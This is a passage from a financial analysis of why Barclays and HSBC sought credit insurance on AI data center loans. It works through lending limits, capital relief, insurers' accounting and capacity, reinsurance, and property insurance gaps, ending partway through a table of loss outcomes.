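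Limits have become a problem in Asia as well. Andrew Ashman, who heads Barclays' loan-arranging team in Asia-Pacific, told Bloomberg that banks there were reporting very high exposure to data centers and would probably favor borrowers they knew or deals that paid more (*باركليز*, Al Eqtisadiah, 1 September 2026). Crédit Agricole's investment bank had tried to sell part of a Hong Kong data center loan, and Morgan Stanley had considered an SRT.

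### Does this apply to Barclays?

Ashman was describing other lenders as well as Barclays's market, and did not say that Barclays had reached a limit. A colleague, Richard Satchwell, said bank loans could not supply all the money data centers were likely to need, and that Barclays was looking at ways for its clients to issue bonds instead. Barclays can earn fees from arranging those bonds. Still, eight weeks before news of the insurance talks, its senior bankers knew that other banks were running short of room for data center loans. That would make it harder for Barclays to share new loans with them, and more likely that it would keep large pieces itself.

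Asia is unlikely to account for most of the debt Barclays wanted to insure. Barclays was seeking cover on more than $10 billion. Data center borrowers across the region had taken out a record $15 billion of loans by that point in 2026, but from many banks.

The legal limit is unlikely to have prompted the talks. Debt of $10 billion would reach the limit of 25% of Tier 1 capital only at a bank with $40 billion or less of that capital, and only if all the debt depended on one tenant or connected group. The Barclays group has more capital than that. One of its subsidiaries could have a lower limit, but nothing published suggests that any was close to it.

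An internal limit is more plausible. Claims Journal reported that Barclays sought more than 50% cover on some of the loans. That would make sense if Barclays had already lent a great deal to those borrowers or tenants, like the bank that had to insure two thirds of each loan to get back to $2 billion. But Barclays could also have wanted the most capital relief where risk weights were highest, or asked for more cover where insurers were willing to provide it.

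Knowing the tenants' names would help distinguish between these explanations. If the loans with the highest cover all depended on Oracle, for instance, the most likely reason would be a tenant limit. It would be capital if those loans had little in common except high risk weights.

### Does it apply to HSBC?

The case that the bank was close to its limit is weaker for HSBC. HSBC describes its exposure as small. That exposure could still fill a small limit, but the hedges HSBC chose do not fit that explanation especially well.

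One reason is the mixed set of project loans that Duarte and Baigorri described. Insuring a power plant or a toll road would not free up room under a data center limit, though it could help with a limit on all project finance or with capital. If HSBC broadened its request only to satisfy insurers, the mix is better evidence of the insurers' limits than of HSBC's.

HSBC's planned SRT on data center loans would also be an inefficient way to make room under a lending limit. In the earlier comparison, the SRT covered at most $100 million of losses on a $1 billion portfolio, while insurance on half of each loan could cover $500 million. If a bank measures its limit by the amount it could lose, the insurance would make five times as much room. HSBC's interest in an SRT is therefore modest evidence that a data center limit was not its main concern.

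## Does insuring the loans lead to more AI lending?

Insurance can give a bank room to make more AI loans, but the bank may choose not to make them. Claims Journal reported that Barclays wanted cover to create capacity as hyperscalers' funding needs soared. By mid-November, some other banks were turning away AI borrowers and selling loans they already had.

### How one loan makes room for the next

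A bank that arranges a data center loan earns a fee at the start and interest over the life of the loan. Suppose a bank lends $1 billion, charges a 1% fee, and earns 2 percentage points more in interest than it pays to borrow the money. It earns $10 million up front and $20 million a year. It then insures half of the loan at an annual premium of 1% of the insured amount, or $5 million. The borrower still pays interest on the whole loan, so the bank still earns $10 million a year on the insured half, minus the $5 million premium.

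The bank has to make another loan to collect another arrangement fee. If its first loan used up a $1 billion exposure limit, insuring half of that loan makes room for a second one of $500 million. Insuring half of the second loan makes room for a third loan of $250 million. The loans get smaller because the uninsured half of each one still counts toward the limit.

The room for further lending shrinks faster if the bank is short of capital. If the risk weight is 100% for the borrower and 50% for the insurer, a half-insured loan still needs 75% of its original capital, so the insurance frees only 25% of that capital for the next loan.

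| | Size if an exposure limit is the constraint | Size if capital is the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| First loan | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |
| Second loan | $500 million | $250 million |
| Third loan | $250 million | $63 million |
| Fourth loan | $125 million | $16 million |
| Total if the rounds never stopped | $2,000 million | $1,333 million |

The totals come from

total lending = first loan ÷ (1 − share of the room that insurance frees),

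where the share is 50% under the exposure limit and 25% under the capital constraint. On the same assumptions, a bank that insured half of $10 billion of loans could eventually lend up to $10 billion more if a limit was its problem, or about $3.3 billion more if capital was. A bank short of both could lend only the smaller amount.

The rounds would be slow. In late October, the head of technology, media and telecoms lending at a large European bank said the bank was close to its capacity for the sector. According to 金融界's *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026), a Chinese news report, the banker said that selling debt or transferring its risk could take five months, which limited how quickly the bank could free capital for new deals. At that pace, the fourth loan in the table would come 15 months after the first. The banker's account shows that at least one European bank was hedging these loans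 in order to make new ones, but it is not direct evidence about Barclays because the banker spoke anonymously.

### How much money AI companies want

In April 2025, McKinsey forecast $6.7 trillion in spending on data centers of all kinds by 2030, including about $1.5 trillion for ordinary computing. In September 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, expected cumulative investment in AI infrastructure to approach $9 trillion by 2031, the *Hong Kong Economic Journal* (信報財經新聞) reported. The difference between the two forecasts is a poor measure of how fast expectations rose, because the newer one covers an extra year and only AI.

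Neither is a forecast of borrowing, because companies can pay for part of the investment from their earnings. That part was shrinking. In May, analysts at PIMCO estimated the five big hyperscalers' capital spending at nearly $690 billion in 2026 and $870 billion in 2027. Spending would take 94% of their operating cash flow in both years, up from 40% in 2023, according to International Banker. In 2026 that would leave them about $44 billion for dividends, share buybacks and everything else.

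Borrowing for AI was already very large by the time Barclays approached insurers. Companies had raised more than $450 billion in debt for AI by late October, according to 杨's *全球投资级企业债利差创一年半新高，AI融资潮冲击信用市场*. John Lloyd, who runs multi-strategy credit at the asset manager Janus Henderson, expected the total to approach $1 trillion in 2027.

Meta told investors in its October filing that it was considering raising hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, starting that autumn. Its spending commitments had grown from about $700 billion in July to about $825 billion, and it wanted to borrow before competitors used up the available financing. Barclays' credit analysts compared this to a prisoner's dilemma in a report on 23 October, according to 李 in *AI交易何时止跌？*. Each company gains by borrowing early, but if they all do, they all pay higher interest rates. The analysts' report shows that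 people at Barclays expected heavy demand for financing in the same week that its lenders were talking to insurers. It doesn't reveal why Barclays wanted insurance, because banks keep their analysts separate from their lending teams.

Matt Brill, who manages investment-grade bonds at Invesco, expects hyperscalers' free cash flow (what is left after capital spending) to reach a low of about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive again by 2029. If so, he writes in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (2026), their need to borrow could start to fall in 2028. A bank that wanted a share of this lending had good reason to make room for new loans before 2027, especially if each hedge took five months.

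### The strain in October

Pablo Salame complained on 26 October that the market lacked a good way to offload the risk of AI debt, after two weeks of record prices for insuring AI companies' debt. On 15 October, Reuters' *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles* (2026) reported that the price of a five-year credit default swap on Oracle had reached a record 2.88% a year, or $288,000 to insure $10 million of its debt. The same protection cost $424,000 a year for SoftBank, a large investor in AI, and more than $1 million for CoreWeave.

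A week later, Meta's swaps hit a record 114.79 basis points, or about $115,000 a year to insure $10 million of debt. According to KSL's *Meta's credit risk indicator hits record high on increased AI spending plan*, Meta had just raised the low end of its 2026 capital spending forecast to $135 billion and reported its first negative free cash flow since 2012.

Swaps on Meta's debt could reach a record price even if traders thought a default was unlikely. If lenders would lose 60% of their money in a default, a premium of 1.15% would match the expected loss when the chance of default was about 1.9% a year. Traders probably put the chance well below that, because sellers of protection also charge for taking the risk. Banks that buy swaps to hedge their loans can also push up the price, even if nobody's view of Meta has changed.

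Borrowing had also become more expensive. Carolyn Campbell, a Morgan Stanley strategist, said the yield on the highest-rated data center bonds had risen from less than 5% at the start of 2026 to nearly 7%. A project company with $2 billion of debt would pay about $40 million more a year if its interest rate rose by two percentage points. Riskier borrowers paid far more. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs had to offer investors a bigger discount and more interest on a $5 billion loan to the neocloud Volta Infrastructure Holdings, raising the loan's yield above 11%. 金融界 counted at least 18 data center financings with double-digit yields in the markets for low-rated bonds and loans.

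John Yovanovic of MetLife Investment Management explained why investors were holding back even at these yields. If banks keep bringing out new deals on better terms for investors, a deal that looks attractive over ten years can lose value within weeks. Investors who expect this are better off waiting, which leaves the banks with loans they had planned to pass on.

Tucker Roberts of Citadel Securities, a trading firm with the same founder as Salame's Citadel, identified another problem. A growing number of projects rely on guarantees or leases from the same few highly rated companies. Investors may be willing to lend to one project that Google supports but not to a tenth. Insurance helps with this only if insurers have less exposure to those companies than bond investors do.

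The trouble was mostly confined to AI. Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) reported that in September buyers were already cautious about AI companies' bonds but were bidding eagerly for those of banks and industrial firms. Even in late October, highly rated US companies paid only 87 basis points more than the government to borrow, below the ten-year average of about 109. Barclays' analysts estimated that AI-related bonds paid about 35 basis points more than the investment-grade average.

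### What had changed by December

The broader bond market recovered in November. By the end of the month, the extra yield on highly rated US corporate bonds was back in the high 70s of basis points, according to Brill. That average covers many industries, so it can fall while data center developers still struggle to borrow.

Investors had also become stricter about terms. They wanted faster repayment, stronger leases and more collateral, and they preferred finished buildings to construction sites. Brill was keeping cash in reserve because he expected prices to become more attractive. Invesco may own some of the bonds he discusses, but owning them would give it little reason to predict that they will get cheaper.

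Bond investors' preference for finished buildings matters because banks often lend during construction and expect the borrower to repay them by issuing bonds later. If investors wait until the building is open and leased, banks hold the loans for longer, and the loans keep using up their capital and lending limits. Insurance is then more useful to a bank that wants to keep lending, because it can free some of that capacity during construction.

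### Were the banks afraid of losses?

A bank that expected AI borrowers to default would also want insurance, and some banks were becoming more worried. On 9 November, Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026) reported that some were reluctant to finance more AI deals, even with guarantees from the biggest technology companies. The Korea Daily's *AI investment risk* (2026) reported that banks were also reducing their loans to data centers and asking for higher interest rates. Techkoll's *Banker säljer skulder kopplade till datacenter och AI-chip* (2026), which relays a Financial Times story, described lenders selling data center and chip debt to cut their exposure as public opposition threatened large projects.

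A bank that wants to lend more and a bank that fears losses might buy the same policy, but they should behave differently afterward.

| | The bank wants to lend more | The bank fears losses |
|---|---|---|
| New data center loans | Continue after it buys insurance | Shrink or stop, even if insurance is available |
| Risk it keeps | Falls on each loan, but new loans bring the total back up | Falls on each loan and in total |
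| Price it will pay to shed risk | No more than the new business is worth | More, including a loss on a sale |
| Interest it charges | Close to its competitors' rates | High enough to turn many borrowers away |

If a bank insures half of $10 billion in loans, it keeps $5 billion of the risk. It can then make no new loans and stay at $5 billion, or lend another $10 billion, insure half of that, and return to $10 billion of risk. Outsiders who know only about the insurance cannot tell which the bank intends.

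The premium would help show whether a bank bought insurance to lend more or because it feared losses. In the earlier example, the bank earned 2 percentage points on the loan and paid 1% for insurance. If insurers charged 2%, the bank would earn only the arrangement fee on the insured half, so a bank that wanted to grow would buy only if the room freed for new loans was valuable enough. A bank that feared losses might pay 2% or more. Neither Barclays nor HSBC has disclosed a price.

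The timing slightly suggests that Barclays wanted insurance so it could lend more. Reuters wrote that the banks now holding back had been lining up to fund AI deals only a few weeks earlier. Barclays was talking to insurers during those weeks, before the stock market fall of 5 November wiped $2.5 trillion off the Nasdaq 100. But swap prices had already reached records by mid-October, so the bank had plenty of warning that others were worried.

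Even the November refusals are not clear evidence of fear, because a bank may already have too many loans that depend on the company offering the guarantee. Lending had also kept growing in Asia-Pacific, where banks had little capacity for more loans. By the start of September, data center loans there were up 27% from the same period in 2025, according to Al Eqtisadiah.

Barclays could have had both motives. A bank may think AI loans have become riskier and still want the fees, the interest and the client. It would then keep lending but insure a larger share of each loan, which is consistent with Barclays' reported request for more than 50% cover on some facilities.

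### Do banks that hedge lend more?

Research on earlier hedges suggests that insuring loans does lead to more lending, though how much more is uncertain. In an early study, *Credit derivatives and bank credit supply* (2009), economist Beverly Hirtle of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York used data on individual business loans to see whether US banks that used more credit derivatives lent more or on better terms. Large companies got longer maturities and lower interest spreads on new loans from these banks. The effect on the amount of lending was weaker, and companies drawing on credit lines they had negotiated earlier did not benefit in the same way.

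If insurance works similarly, it may do more to make loans cheaper or longer for projects with strong tenants than to finance projects that would otherwise get no loan. Hirtle thought the benefits went mainly to large companies because banks can hedge their debt with derivatives. Insurance might spread the benefits a little further, since insurers can cover loans to project companies whose debt has no swap market.

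Benedikt Goderis, Ian Marsh and colleagues found a larger effect in *Bank behaviour with access to credit risk transfer markets* (2007). They compared banks that had and had not issued a collateralized loan obligation, a security that passes the risk of a pool of loans to investors. The issuers' target level of lending rose by about 50%, but their actual lending took several years to reach that target. The increase is between the 33% for the capital-constrained bank in the example and the 100% under an exposure limit.

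The main objection to such comparisons is that banks don't adopt hedges at random. A bank that already plans to expand has the most reason to issue its first collateralized loan obligation, so some of the 50% might have happened anyway.

In a 2004 study of whether US banks use hedging to become safer or to do more business, Sinan Cebenoyan and Philip Strahan found that banks that both bought and sold loans to manage their risk had less capital than other banks and put a larger share of their assets into risky loans for business and property. Barclays' reported plan would follow the same pattern of shedding some risk and then taking on more.

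More recent figures on SRTs show how quickly banks are adopting them, but not whether banks lend more as a result. *Securitisation exposures surge 80% at European banks as risk density falls* (Buttle, 2026) reports that European banks' securitization exposures grew by 80% over four years, while the risk-weighted assets attached to them grew by only 52%. Synthetic positions, the category that includes most SRTs, more than doubled. The banks therefore needed about 16% less capital for each dollar of these exposures than four years earlier. To find out whether they used the freed capital for new loans, a researcher would have to compare their lending with that of similar banks that did not use SRTs. For insurance, a researcher could make a comparison like this using the EU's 2025 rule change, which reduced capital relief for some banks much more than for others.

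Even if insured banks lend more, AI companies might not borrow more in total. Gabriel Jiménez, Atif Mian and colleagues found this pattern in Spain before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that could securitize property loans lent more to other businesses, but companies that already had bank loans mostly borrowed less elsewhere, so their total borrowing hardly changed. A developer with Microsoft as a tenant has many possible lenders, so a loan from Barclays may only replace one from a private credit fund. A loan is more likely to finance a project that would not otherwise be built when the developer's other lenders have reached their limits.

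### Where Barclays and HSBC differ

A desire to lend more to the AI industry explains Barclays's interest in insurance much better than HSBC's. Barclays reportedly aimed to increase its lending to the industry. It was seeking cover on a large amount of AI debt, and its bankers were looking for ways to finance more data centers in Asia. HSBC's chief financial officer said that data center lending was not a significant part of the bank's growth. If insurance freed up lending capacity, HSBC might still want to use it for other clients.

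If HSBC insured half of a $1 billion portfolio, the approximate size of its planned SRT, it could lend at most another $1 billion on the assumptions used earlier, or $333 million if capital was the constraint. Barclays could lend at most about $10 billion more, which is around 1% of the AI debt that John Lloyd expects companies to issue in 2027. The effect on AI lending would be larger if many banks bought insurance for the same purpose, but they would be competing for cover from the same insurers.

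## What would insurers take onto their balance sheets?

If Barclays insured half of $10 billion in data center loans, insurers would promise to pay up to $5 billion. They would record premiums and an estimate of future claims, but almost none of the $5 billion would appear on their balance sheets on the day they signed. They would also need capital in case the estimate was too low.

### Who sells this insurance

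Banks buy much of this cover in the credit and political risk market, where insurers also protect exporters against customers who don't pay and investors against governments that seize property. Many of the sellers are syndicates at Lloyd's of London, an insurance marketplace. A syndicate is a group of investors whose money backs the policies its underwriters sign. Specialty insurers such as Axis and Convex sell similar policies, as do Munich Re and Swiss Re, which are better known as reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers).

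*Structured Credit and Political Risk Insurance Market Update* (2026), by the insurance broker Gallagher, adds managing general agents to the list. These agents choose the risks and write the policies, but an insurer supplies the capital and is liable for the claims. A bank that buys from an agent therefore has to check the insurer's rating.

### What an insurer records

In the earlier example, four insurers covered half of a $500 million loan. The largest promised to pay up to $100 million for a premium of $1 million in the first year. The premium falls with the loan balance, so this insurer collects $5.5 million over ten years if the borrower never defaults.

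A bank that lends $100 million records a $100 million asset. An insurer that covers the loan faces the same default risk but has lent no money, so it has no loan to record. It also does not record a $100 million debt, because it will owe money only if the borrower stops paying.

The amount the insurer records depends on the accounting rules. Under IFRS 17, the international standard for insurance, it estimates everything it will receive and pay over the life of the policy. Here it expects $5.5 million of premiums and about $2.2 million of claims. It records the remaining $3.3 million, minus costs, as profit gradually as it provides the cover. At the start these entries roughly cancel out, so the promise adds almost nothing to its reported liabilities. American insurers and Lloyd's syndicates follow somewhat different rules, but they don't book the full $100 million either.

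In the example, the borrower defaulted at the end of the fourth year. By then the insurer had collected $3.4 million in premiums, and its share of the unpaid loan was $70 million. It paid the $70 million and recovered $42 million after the bank sold the building. The net loss of $28 million was more than eight times the premiums from this policy, so the insurer needs many other policies on which it pays nothing.

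### Capital for a bad year

Regulators also require insurers to hold capital for worse-than-expected years. Under UK and EU rules, an insurer needs enough to survive a loss expected only once in 200 years. For data center loans, the amount depends mostly on whether the loans would default at the same time.

Suppose an insurer covers $10 million of each of the ten loans in the earlier example, which each have a 1% chance of default in a year, and loses 40% of that amount when a loan defaults. If the defaults are unrelated, the chance of two or more in the same year is 0.43%, which is less than one in 200, so the insurer has to be able to survive one default, a loss of $4 million. If one company rents all ten buildings and its failure would cause all ten loans to default, the insurer has a 1% chance of losing $40 million and has to be able to survive that loss. Its expected loss is $400,000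 a year in both cases.

At a premium of 1%, the ten policies bring in $1 million a year, or $600,000 after expected losses and before costs. That is a return of 15% on $4 million of capital but only 1.5% on $40 million.

Real insurers calculate their capital for all their business together. A company that also covers hurricanes and shipwrecks needs less extra capital for data center loans than this example implies, because a tenant's failure is unlikely to coincide with a hurricane. This gives insurers an advantage over a bank that already has many loans to the technology industry. The advantage shrinks with each data center loan they insure, so an insurer has good reason to limit its exposure to the sector, as banks do.

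### How reinsurance spreads the risk

Insurers pass part of the risk they cover to reinsurers. In a quota share, a reinsurer takes a fixed percentage of the premiums and the claims, and pays the insurer a commission for finding and managing the business. In excess-of-loss reinsurance, the reinsurer pays only the part of a loss above an agreed amount. The insurer that lost $28 million in the example would have lost $14 million with a 50% quota share, or $10 million with excess-of-loss cover for everything above $10 million. Under both arrangements, the insurer still owes the bank the whole claim.

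This reinsurance became slightly cheaper in the January 2026 renewals. Howden Re, a reinsurance broker, reported that commissions on quota shares rose moderately, so insurers kept a little more of the premium.

Reinsurance can also concentrate risk again. If the four insurers in the example each passed half of their share to the same reinsurer, it would hold $125 million of the risk, more than any of the four originally held. Intelligent Insurer's *Why reinsurers may be underestimating their data centre exposure* describes how a reinsurer can build up a large exposure to one site through different insurers, contracts and types of insurance without noticing, because the site is recorded inconsistently across them.

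### What insurers have paid to banks

In 2025 insurers accepted 136 claims, worth $438 million, under policies that protect banks and other regulated financial institutions against borrowers who do not pay. The figures come from *Claims under policies covering comprehensive non-payment for regulated financial institutions*, an annual survey of the London market by the Lloyd's Market Association.

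| Year | Claims | Total | Average claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 140 | $1,010 million | $7.2 million |
| 2022 | 190 | $530 million | $2.8 million |
| 2023 | 227 | $537 million | $2.4 million |
| 2024 | 185 | $401 million | $2.2 million |
| 2025 | 136 | $438 million | $3.2 million |

The claims in the table total $2.9 billion over five years. A data center loan could produce a far larger claim than those. In the earlier example, insurers paid $175 million after a single default, more than the $160 million of claims from all of Europe in 2025.

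The survey separates trade finance, such as a loan to buy a shipment of copper, from other lending. Ten of the 2025 claims, worth $58 million or 13% of the total, were not trade-related. Those ten may not be the best guide to data centers, because the survey's broad definition of trade includes loans secured by assets, so a loan secured by a data center could be classified as either.

Mining of non-ferrous metals accounted for $72 million of the claims and leasing of passenger aircraft for $64 million. None of the 37 industries in the 2025 list is data processing or hosting. A company that owned a single data center might appear under real estate or commercial construction instead, but claims in those categories totaled only about $26 million. London insurers therefore had little or no experience of paying claims for failed data centers when Barclays and HSBC approached them.

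Insurers paid most of the claims in the survey on time. They paid three late because of processing problems and held back $89 million on another four while they asked the authorities about sanctions. David Powell of the Lloyd's Market Association said the results showed the market's continued reliability (Musselwhite, 2026, *Trade credit insurance ‘a vital enabler of global trade’*). That is fair for the claims in the survey, but these include only claims that insurers were contractually required to accept, so the survey doesn't measure how often insurers told a bank that its policy did not cover the loss.

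Participation is also voluntary. Eighteen brokers and insurers supplied the 2025 data, so the survey omits claims that none of them handled. It counts each proof of loss as a separate claim, so a borrower that missed four installments could appear four times. One broker's records can also differ considerably from the market's. *Global CPRI Claims Review 2025* (Simpson, 2026) reported that credit and political risk claims in WTW's own database reached a five-year high of $85.4 million in 2025, while the market survey's total for that year was the second lowest of the five. WTW, the parent of the broker Willis, contributes to the survey, but its own total includes political risk claims and covers only its clients.

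The survey doesn't report how much cover was in force, so it is hard to judge whether $438 million in claims is a lot. The banks in the IACPM survey had insured about $191 billion of exposure at the end of 2024, and the 2025 claims would be 0.23% of that. The two surveys cover different groups of banks and insurers, so the true rate could easily be half or twice that. The comparison still suggests that the expected loss of 0.4% a year in the earlier examples is not too optimistic for an ordinary loan, but data center loans have too little history to tell whether the same is true for them.

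### What $5 billion of cover could cost

This illustration uses invented rates of default and loss. Suppose that after insurers promise the $5 billion, borrowers default on 10% of the loans, and lenders lose 40% of what those borrowers owed:

insurers' loss = $5 billion × 10% × 40% = $200 million.

At a premium of 1%, the policies bring in $50 million a year, so the loss would use up four years of premiums. The loss would be more than three times the value of the non-trade claims in the London survey for 2025, and a little under half the value of all claims in the survey.

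The insurers might need much more than $200 million in cash at first. If they settled each defaulted loan in full before the lenders sold the buildings, they would pay $500 million and recover $300 million later. The survey totals appear to be before recoveries, so $500 million is the fairer comparison. A payout of that size would have more than doubled the claims of 2025.

If half of the loans defaulted, the final loss would be $1 billion, about the same as all claims in 2021. The insurers would lose the full $5 billion only if every borrower defaulted before repaying anything and the buildings turned out to be worthless. An insurer therefore needs much less than $5 billion of capital, but more than enough to cover the expected loss of $20 million a year, because a large tenant could fail.

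### Some insurers were already full

By May 2026, several providers of non-trade credit insurance were "approaching sector limits" or "already full on data center exposure", according to the broker Willis's annual market survey, quoted in Claims Journal. The survey also found that credit insurers had taken on more data center debt.

"Several" could mean a few companies or most of those that cover this kind of loan. The previous year's edition, *Credit and Political Risk Insurance Capacity Survey and Market Update 2025* (Ashworth, 2025), covered 75 insurers, up from 67 the year before, and only some of them insure loans unrelated to trade. Willis earns commission when it places policies, so it gains little from telling clients that insurers are at capacity, though a warning of scarcity might persuade some to buy sooner.

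The market's total capacity looks ample by comparison. In March 2026, Gallagher wrote that insurers could together cover more than $4 billion of a single transaction with a government borrower, and nearly as much for a private one. In January 2020, the figure for non-trade loans was $1.75 billion, the smallest of the four categories in Intelligent Insurer's *Credit & political risk insurance capacity grows despite rising risks, says Gallagher* (2020).

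These figures are a poor guide to how much a bank can insure, because brokers add up the most that each insurer says it could take on one deal, and insurers often take much less. GTR's *Trade credit robust as political risk capacity contracts* calls the amounts in an earlier Willis survey "notional". Ashworth gives the example of a company that could take $150 million in theory but only ever takes $30 million or $50 million.

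The other reason is that a limit per deal doesn't show how many similar deals an insurer will accept. If the $10 billion consists of ten $1 billion loans and the bank wants to insure half of each, it needs ten insurers per loan at $50 million each. If the same ten joined every deal, each would end up with $500 million of data center risk. If each has a sector limit of $200 million, they are all full after four loans, and the bank needs 25 insurers for the whole portfolio while other banks are seeking cover from the same companies.

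Sector limits could also explain why HSBC moved from a portfolio of only data center loans to a broader set of projects. An insurer close to its data center limit could still write a large policy on a mixed portfolio, because only part of the policy would count toward that limit.

### What would make more room

Insurers reported strong demand from banks in early 2026. In a survey by the trade body ICISA, 67% of credit and political risk insurers said demand had grown over the previous year, and 78% mentioned financial institutions as a source of growth. *The 2026 Bifurcation* (Wulff, 2026) lists data center portfolios among the fast-growing assets that these clients wanted to insure. The insurers cited capital relief and exposure management equally often, at 44% each, so the survey does not identify either as the main reason banks buy insurance.

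Prices in the wider credit insurance market were falling despite strong demand. Howden Re described steady declines for standardized risks as insurers competed for them, while demand still exceeded capacity in certain areas. Gallagher found that premiums, measured as a share of the bank's interest margin, had often dropped well below historic levels. These lower prices don't mean that Barclays could find $5 billion of cover for data center loans, because an insurer can have plenty of room for loans to steelmakers and none for data centers.

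A higher premium might persuade an insurer to raise its sector limit, but the increase may have to be large. In the example of ten buildings with the same tenant, the insurer earned 1.5% on its capital. To earn 15%, it would have to charge 6.4% a year instead of 1%, which no bank earning an interest margin of 2 percentage points could afford. Most data center portfolios have more than one tenant, so the necessary increase would be smaller, but it would grow as the insurer added loans that depended on the same few companies.

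Higher prices would also change which banks buy. In the earlier calculation, capital relief on a strong project loan insured by an A-rated company was worth about 0.34% a year, whatever the premium. If insurers raised the premium from 1% to 1.5%, banks that wanted mainly capital relief would be the first to drop out. The remaining buyers would tend to be banks that were close to a lending limit or worried about losses, so an insurer might reasonably ask why a bank was still willing to pay.

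New entrants could help more, since an insurer that has never covered a data center loan has its whole limit free. Howden Re reported that several insurers entered the market in 2025 and that existing ones offered more per deal. But the number of experienced underwriters has not kept up, and newcomers pay heavily to hire them. Some senior managers also regard this insurance as a niche they might leave if losses were larger than expected. If a newcomer left, the bank would keep the policies it had already bought but lose a source of cover for its next loans. That matters most to a bank like Barclays, which reportedly wanted insurance so it could keep lending.

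Reinsurance can let an insurer sell more cover than its own limit. If a $200 million limit applies only to the risk the insurer keeps, it can sell $400 million of cover and pass half to a reinsurer. The reinsurance industry is large enough to do this. According to ProgramBusiness' *Reinsurance Capital Hits Record $648 Billion in 2025, Gallagher Re Reports*, its capital grew by 11% in 2025. But that capital also has to pay for hurricanes, earthquakes and lawsuits, and reinsurers are wary of credit risk. In the ICISA survey, 73% of reinsurers expected claims to increase, the highest share in any part of the market. Reinsurers can also reach their own limits, and sooner than insurers do if many insurers pass them risk from the same tenants.

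### One data center, three exposures

An insurer that guarantees part of a loan may also insure the building and own the project's bonds. These are separate risks, and the same event affects them differently.

Property insurance pays for physical damage, such as a fire or flood, and often for income lost during repairs. If an AI company stops paying its rent and leaves an undamaged building, the property insurer owes nothing, however much the lenders lose. The credit policy covers missed loan payments, so a fire triggers it only if the borrower then misses a payment. Bonds are an investment, so their owner loses money if the borrower defaults or if the price falls before then.

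The table shows a hypothetical insurer that covers $50 million under a credit policy and $200 million under the property policy, and owns $80 million of the project's bonds. In this example, the lenders and the bondholders both lose 40% after a default.

| Event | Credit policy | Property policy | Bonds | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors lose confidence in AI and the bonds fall by 10%, but the borrower keeps paying | None | None | $8 million | $8 million |
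| The tenant leaves and the borrower defaults | $20 million | None | $32 million | $52 million |
| A fire destroys the site and property insurance pays for everything | None | $200 million | None | $200 million |
| A fire destroys the site, property insurance is too small and the borrower defaults | $20 million | $200 million | $32 million | $252 million |

In the last case, one event hits all three. This can happen only if a disaster strikes a site that its owner has not insured for its full value, and such sites are becoming common.

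### Too valuable to insure in full

S&P Global Ratings expects the property at a single large data center site to be worth $20 billion to $30 billion, according to its *Data Centers Offer A Hyperscale Pool Of Insurable Risks*. By comparison, the largest bridges and tunnels need insurance of $5 billion to $10 billion. Kelly Kinzer, who runs construction insurance at Zurich, said the average data center project in its portfolio was worth $150 million five years ago and $3 billion now, according to Claims Journal's *Zurich Sees Data Center Boom Spurring Insurance Securitization* (2026). Kinzer said there "simply is not enough insurance capacity in the marketplace today."

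S&P found that some large insurers will now cover a few billion dollars of property at one site. That is far more than the $30 million or $50 million that a credit insurer might take on a loan, partly because disasters rarely destroy everything at once. *Willis urges data centre sector to rethink insurance buying* (Jimenez-Sanchez, 2026) reports Willis's estimate that the world's insurers could provide at most about $15 billion of cover for one site. That would leave half the value of a $30 billion campus uninsured. *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates* (Rosanes, 2026) similarly estimates that up to half may be uninsured.

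Willis argued that many owners may be buying more cover than they need because they have not worked out how much they could lose. That is plausible for a campus of many separate buildings, where a single fire would probably damage only a few, although a tornado or an earthquake could damage many more.

This gap also hurts lenders. If a storm destroys a site and insurance pays for half of it, the owner may be unable to rebuild, the tenant may have the right to leave, and the project company may default. Carrier Management suggests that the shortage of property insurance could limit how much lenders will provide, and notes that additional guarantees cover the shortfall at Meta's Hyperion project. An insurer asked to guarantee a loan therefore has to look at the building's property insurance as well as the tenant's credit.

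Outside investors may supply some of the missing property cover by buying insurance-linked securities, which pay a regular return unless a specified disaster happens. *ILS capital can absorb data centre exposures* (Willard, 1 December 2026) reported that leaders in that market thought it could take on data center risks, although pricing and concentration remained concerns. This would not directly help Barclays or HSBC because, as Claims Journal points out, these investors bear the risk of damage but not the risk that a data center proves unprofitable. It might help indirectly if an insurer counts property and credit cover toward a single limit for data centers, because passing on the property risk would leave the insurer more room to insure loans.

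### Adding up the three

Insurers collect premiums years before they pay some claims, and they invest the money in the meantime, largely in bonds. Some of those bonds now finance data centers. In June, *Insurers are funding AI infrastructure* (Lucas, 2026) reported that the NAIC, through which American state insurance regulators set common standards, was examining the credit risk of these investments and whether their ratings were sound.

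The overlap between bonds and credit policies is probably largest at groups that own a life insurer. Life insurers need long-dated investments to match pensions and other long-term promises, while a specialty insurer at Lloyd's tends to hold safer, shorter-dated bonds. A group with both kinds of business could own Meta's bonds in one subsidiary and insure a bank against default by Meta's landlord in another.

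Insurers can struggle to calculate their total exposure to one data center, even for property cover alone. Swiss Re found that insurers sometimes receive separate requests to cover the buildings, the equipment and the power plant at one site, according to Risk & Insurance's *Data Centers Powering AI Create Unprecedented Risk Accumulation Challenges for Insurers*. Different underwriters may accept these requests without realizing that one explosion could lead to claims on all three. Credit policies make the total even harder to calculate because they name a borrower rather than a building, and banks usually keep them confidential.

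S&P did not expect property cover for data centers to affect insurers' ratings in the near term, because the amounts insurers keep after reinsurance are still fairly modest. It planned to watch how well insurers track concentrated risks. An insurer that starts adding up its exposure to data centers across loans, buildings and bonds may find it is closer to its limit than its credit underwriters thought, and would then have less cover to offer the next bank.

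## Would the risk really leave the banks?

If HSBC or Barclays insured half of a data center loan, the bank would still bear the other half of any loss. It could also bear part of the insured half if the insurers refused a claim, failed, or declined to renew a policy that ended before the loan did.

### One loan, five outcomes

In the earlier example, a bank insured half of a $500 million loan with four insurers. The borrower defaulted when it owed $350 million, and the building sold for $210 million, leaving a loss of $140 million. The table compares that outcome with four others.

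| Outcome | Loss on the loan | Insurers' payments, after recoveries | Premiums and legal costs | Total cost to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No default | None | None | $13.75 million | $13.75 million |
| Default, insurers pay in full | $140 million | $70 million | $8.5 million | $78.5 million |
| Default, insurers dispute the claim and pay half | $140 million | $35 million | $13.5 million | $118.5 million |
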